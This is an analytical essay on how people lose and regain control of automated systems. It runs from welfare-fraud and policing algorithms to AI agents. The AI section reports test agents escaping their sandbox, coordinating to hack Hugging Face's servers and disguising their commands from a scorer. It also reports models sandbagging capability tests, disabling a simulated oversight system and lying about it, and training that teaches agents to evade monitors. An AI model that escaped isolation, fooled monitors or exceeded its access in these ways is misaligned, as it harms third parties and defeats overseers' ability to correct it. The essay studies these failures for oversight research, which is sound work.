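The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to search for benefit and tax fraud in selected neighbourhoods, many of them poor. It could combine records on work, debts, housing and benefits, but residents could not find out how it assessed them. Civil-rights groups sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

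The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol two months later. The chief cited its cost during the pandemic, although activists had campaigned against the software for years. In 2019 the department's inspector general could not determine whether it reduced crime.

The work of both systems continued after they were withdrawn. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch agencies had kept using a modified form of SyRI's approach in poor neighbourhoods. A separate law, which critics call "Super SyRI", took effect in 2025 and lets several partnerships of public bodies combine data to investigate matters such as organised crime. Los Angeles police kept using crime data to decide where to send officers. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed in 2023, but the company that hired its engineers sells another program for directing patrols.

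A determinist could take this as evidence that a useful function will return regardless of what a court decides, but the replacements need not work the same way. Australia, for example, still compares benefit claims with employers' records, but it can now use the pay that employers report each payday, so it can check the right fortnight instead of guessing from an annual total.

Australia has been slower to change the rules for automated decisions in general. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended considering a consistent legal framework and a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, which took over the department's work. But the government has given no date for a draft of the framework, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành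 chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức TTXVN. An independent member of parliament introduced her own bill in September 2026.

The same report describes an Australian tool that decides how much home care older people receive. It often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who meet them are not allowed to correct its results, even when they can see a mistake. These assessors have even less control than the operators Bainbridge described, who could take over from the machine.

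The Dutch government is still trying to repair the harm to parents. It promised each victim at least €30,000, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. Paying them would have cost at least €600 million. A lenient test gets money to real victims sooner, but it also compensates more people who were not victims. A stricter test would have required parents to prove their innocence to the state again.

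The 737 MAX and CrowdStrike's software are both still widely used. The MAX returned to service in the United States about 20 months after regulators grounded it, and CrowdStrike kept most of its customers.

### Does stopping get harder with time?

The six cases suggest that a system's age matters less than how many people depend on it. Police in Los Angeles had used PredPol for about nine years, longer than Robodebt lasted, yet they gave it up without much difficulty. Officers could still patrol without it, and no other agency had built its work around the daily maps. SyRI had produced little that anyone would miss. A Dutch newspaper reported in 2019 that its projects had not yet uncovered any new fraud.

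Airlines, by contrast, had arranged routes, pilots and orders around the MAX, and companies still needed protection from hackers after CrowdStrike failed. In both cases people corrected the system and kept it. This fits Hughes's account, in which momentum comes from commitments that usually, but not always, grow over time. Customers may also have stayed because they thought a corrected product was better than the alternatives, so keeping it does not by itself show that they had lost control.

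Collingridge's other claim, that people know too little at the start, fits these cases poorly. The department responsible for Robodebt had the damaging analysis before the first pilot, and the 2012 test took place about five years before the MAX entered service. Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easy to correct would still have helped, for instance if parliament had required an independent check of the first thousand debts.

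### The corrections nobody hears about

These conclusions rest mainly on scandals, and people seldom write about faults that were fixed within a week. Suppose 100 systems develop serious faults. Owners correct 80 of them after six months and the other 20 after five years, so the average delay is 1.4 years. If all the slow cases become public but only four of the quick ones do, the average among the known cases is 4.25 years. Someone who relied on news reports would think that correcting a faulty system takes about three times as long as it does.

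Public bodies sometimes cancel automated systems quietly. In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled, often because the bodies themselves doubted that the systems worked. The count excludes cancellations that nobody recorded.

The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because some faulty systems run for years without anyone noticing. Between 2003 and 2020 Australian officials used another unlawful method of spreading income across fortnights, and the Ombudsman did not report on it until 2023. We therefore cannot use famous scandals to estimate how often control fails, but they are better evidence of how it fails, especially where we can compare the same case at two dates, as with the cost of refunds in 2017 and 2020.

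To measure how often control fails, researchers would need a register of all automated systems in a given field, including those that never caused trouble. For each system, they would record when it entered use, how many people and organisations depended on it, when its owner first received a credible warning, and when the owner corrected or withdrew it. They would also have to count systems whose owners had been warned but had not yet acted, because omitting them would exclude the slowest cases.

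The researchers could then compare warnings given early in a system's life with similar warnings given late. If owners acted within two years on half of the early warnings and a quarter of the late ones, about 58 cases of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The faults would have to be equally serious, because those that appear in the first year may be easier to fix. A court ruling that makes the same practice unlawful for many agencies at once would allow a fairer comparison, since their systems would differ in age but need the same correction.

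Car recalls provide some evidence that control over a technology shrinks with time. American owners are much less likely to have a recalled part replaced in an old car than in a new one, partly because manufacturers lose track of who owns older cars. However, owners also have less reason to repair an old car.

Researchers would also need access to internal records. Someone relying on newspapers would date the first warning about Robodebt to December 2016 and conclude that the government took three years to act, when it took five.

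## Do AI agents and the systems that monitor them change the question?

Unlike Robodebt's software, AI agents pursue goals that a check could threaten, and recent models often recognise when a task is a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February, some models have scored unusually badly on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

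People react to surveillance too, as burglars do when they learn where patrols go. But unlike the police, an AI company trains the agents it monitors. If it penalises whatever the monitor catches, it may end up training them to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 of 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 90 of these cases. The company trains the model against the caught cases, and the monitor then catches only 9. If the other 81 have stopped, 19 cases remain, including the 10 the monitor missed from the start. If a quarter of the 81 continue in a form the monitor can't detect, about 39 remain, and the monitor catches fewer than one in four. Both outcomes reduce misbehaviour and cut alarms by 90 per cent, so the company can't tell from its alarms which has happened.

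### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have abilities that could undermine control and a tendency to use them, and people must have deployed them where they can get the access they need.

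The report concluded in February that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Models had shown some of the relevant abilities, but mostly in crude forms and in laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Some experts thought human extinction plausible in the future, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

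The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, covering cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. This incident would count under the European definition but not under the report's, because the owner could stop the agent.

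The choice has practical consequences because California's law on advanced AI includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must report. A low threshold for what counts as loss of control brings many reports of minor mishaps, but with a high one, the first report might come too late for anyone to do much about it.

Stix and colleagues propose instead grading events by *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is an event of the greatest possible severity and permanence, such as human extinction. They set the line between the first two grades at a cost of about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for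 cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

A search of 130 works found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. The least expensive would cost about $30 billion, so none was small enough to count as a deviation. Writers had evidently paid most attention to catastrophes, which left little basis for judging the smaller incidents that came next.

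Stix and colleagues graded both severity and persistence by the same cost estimate, so their chart cannot show an event that does little damage but is very hard to reverse. The gradual loss of human influence, which they left out of their study, might well be such an event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July these agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

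OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up for them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

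OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Within hours the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company's computers did not improve the agents' results. This closely fits Wiener's worry about machines that pursue an imitation of their owner's purpose, since OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents pursued a passing score.

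The agents also took goals from one another. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised in its reasoning that the task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

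OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The managers who handled the July alerts remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
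| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service that agents had taken over | Staff rebuild the service and resume testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff stop the tests and, on 20 July, connect them to Hugging Face |

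OpenAI lost control of its agents while they were running. For about twelve days in July, the agents had internet access that they were forbidden to have, and about eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the halt. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, and it announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

Staff had correctly worked out what was happening before the decision on 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening therefore did not fail mainly at sensing. People in one part of the company had knowledge that did not reach those who needed it, as at Three Mile Island.

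OpenAI kept control over the use of its models. Within days of deciding to act, it shut down nearly all work with the models most responsible, and it found and stopped one remaining version on 29 July. It also kept enough control over development to pause some of its training. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this was not a loss of control, because OpenAI regained control at a bearable cost. It was probably a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, unless its full cost turns out to exceed $1.4 billion.

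On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a run therefore did not remove everything it had produced. To restore control, a company also has to find what its agents left on other machines, including machines it doesn't own.

### How far people caused it

Ordinary human choices explain much of the incident. OpenAI gave the agents shared login details, so at first they could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. It switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it set tasks that offered no acceptable way to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

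OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during these tests. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This suggests that the setting strongly affected the model's behavior, although OpenAI designed the measurement after it knew what had gone wrong.

Human error doesn't explain everything. OpenAI left gaps in its defences, but hundreds of agents then searched for more and combined software flaws that neither OpenAI nor its supplier had known about. That active search distinguishes the case from a flood caused by an engineer leaving a dam gate open. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. Nobody chose that behaviour, but it resulted from a process that OpenAI ran.

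Outsiders could check only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date but says its team concentrated on the same week. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the findings. The transcripts were so large that the team had to use AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. The week of the attack is therefore fairly well documented, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions in May and June, which matter more to the question of who was in control.

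On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a failure similar to OpenAI's. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported. As in OpenAI's case, people had set up the tests badly, and they lost control in operation but kept control over use. This kind of mistake is therefore not limited to one firm's culture, though both firms face the same pressure to test powerful models quickly.

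The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has counted such behaviour more systematically. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8 per cent of runs, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 14 per cent. At 8 per cent, a company that ran fifty similar jobs would almost certainly see at least one affected. The count alone does not show how severe the actions were, and agents in everyday use may work under tighter limits.

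### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This text is called a *chain of thought*. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, another program, usually also an AI model, reads the text for signs of trouble and alerts a person if it finds any. This gives the monitor a written plan that may reveal a bad action before it happens.

OpenAI already monitored much of its training in this way, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and had used what it learned to improve the monitors in its investigation. Monitors tuned to one incident are likely to do worse on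 others.

The method depends on the model needing written reasoning for the task, because a model that can plan an attack without writing leaves the monitor nothing to read. The text also has to reflect what actually leads to the action and stay in language the monitor can understand. Agents that talk mostly to one another may drift away from such language. One agent at OpenAI, for example, wrote that its work had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The record of the agent's actions also has to be genuine, so that the monitor can compare the reasoning with the actions.

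The July agents tampered with that record. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent appeared to have run one command but had run another. These were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and the investigators could recognise them. But the same trick would mislead a human reader, and the investigators could miss a better version of it.

Training can also weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning, its model may stop writing down suspicious thoughts but still act on them, as in the example of the 81 cases. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is a problem for the company's main remedy, chain-of-thought monitoring, which it had begun to require a month earlier whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests.

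A good monitor also achieves little if nobody acts on its alarms, as the June alert showed. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which in June meant that somebody had to be convinced the danger justified stopping. If most alarms are false, the rule will interrupt a lot of harmless work, so managers will be tempted to raise the threshold.

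### An early sign of something lasting?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, finished the investigation much more worried than she had expected to be. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and many worked to hide what they had done. She thought the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

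Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies of a model that run inside an AI company without its staff noticing. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. Meanwhile, staff would hand over more and more of their work to AI systems, until the hidden agents controlled the company's research. Governments and armies that depended on the company's systems would then be vulnerable. Cotra also fears that the next such group of agents may try to fool people instead of a scorer, and that there may then be no second warning.

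Her comparison with six months earlier is hard to dismiss, and she had read evidence that few others have seen. But "halfway" has no agreed scale, and the later steps in her account have not happened anywhere. They also have to happen in order. If each of five steps has an even chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole chain has about a 3 per cent chance. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance. Such a chain could start at any of several companies, which would raise the risk, but people who noticed an early step could stop it.

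*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, is more cautious. It concludes that the evidence so far concerns separate abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and does not show that current systems could cause a full one. It also notes that people might deliberately release a highly independent system, or gradually give up control as AI systems gain influence over the economy and government.

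### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main rival view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals, banks and armies will likewise need time to reorganise. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

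That would leave time for ordinary means of control. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that people must either give an AI system perfect goals or check its every action. Engineers can limit what a system is allowed to do, cut it off automatically when it behaves oddly, keep records and have outsiders audit them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, what people have put it in a position to do. A company may own a very capable model and still refuse to let it move money.

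Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites surveys in which Americans took up general-purpose AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But use varied by industry, from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one.

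The July break-in partly fits their view. Separate logins, real isolation and a working alarm procedure are ordinary security measures, and several of them might have prevented it. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents caused harm before anyone had adopted the main model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The incident therefore supports their remedies more than the expectation that companies will apply them in time.

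The two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems soon escape human control. In November 2025 its authors published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI which could match people at almost everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon.

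Other critics think that takeover scenarios rest on weak scholarship. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, including growth curves and calculated tipping points. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humanity or tied the danger to machine consciousness, while few examined the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any such future would depend. Bareis and colleagues want policymakers to study those conditions instead of focusing on the worst imaginable outcome. They worry that this focus draws attention away from present harms, such as the concentration of power in a few technology firms.

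This is a fair criticism of the papers they read, but they searched the databases in September 2024 and excluded the reports and technical tests in which much of the debate takes place. The agents at OpenAI could break into Hugging Face without being conscious, because they only had to keep working towards a score. The incident does support the advice to look at infrastructure, since shared logins and missing monitors explain more of it than any theory of machine minds.

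### What would favour each view

Both sides expect more incidents, so the number of incidents alone will not settle the argument. Use of agents is growing, and incidents could increase even if each task becomes much safer. Suppose an agent without safeguards breaks its limits once in 1,000 tasks, and safeguards make this a hundred times rarer. With those safeguards, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would see an incident about every hundred days, while one that runs 10 million a day would see about a hundred incidents a day.

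The rate per task is more informative. If it falls after companies isolate their tests properly and limit what agents can reach, that will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor that ordinary engineering works. If the rate stays the same or rises, particularly in products with every safeguard switched on, human misconfiguration will be a much weaker explanation.

The time it takes to restore control matters even more. OpenAI took about eight weeks to react and a few days to shut the models down. Cotra's view would gain support if agents kept running after their owner had tried to remove them, or if they began to hide from people and not just from scorers. If a company repeatedly found and removed such agents within hours, that would support the other side.

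Companies could measure this without waiting for a real case. A few engineers could secretly start a harmless program that imitates a rogue deployment and record how long their colleagues take to find and remove it. Companies could also plant known examples of misconduct in the transcripts of each new model and compare the share that monitors catch at the same rate of false alarms. If a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions caught 90 per cent of the examples one year and 60 per cent the next, while a monitor that reads only actions caught 50 per cent in both years, the advantage of reading the reasoning would have fallen from 40 percentage points to 10.
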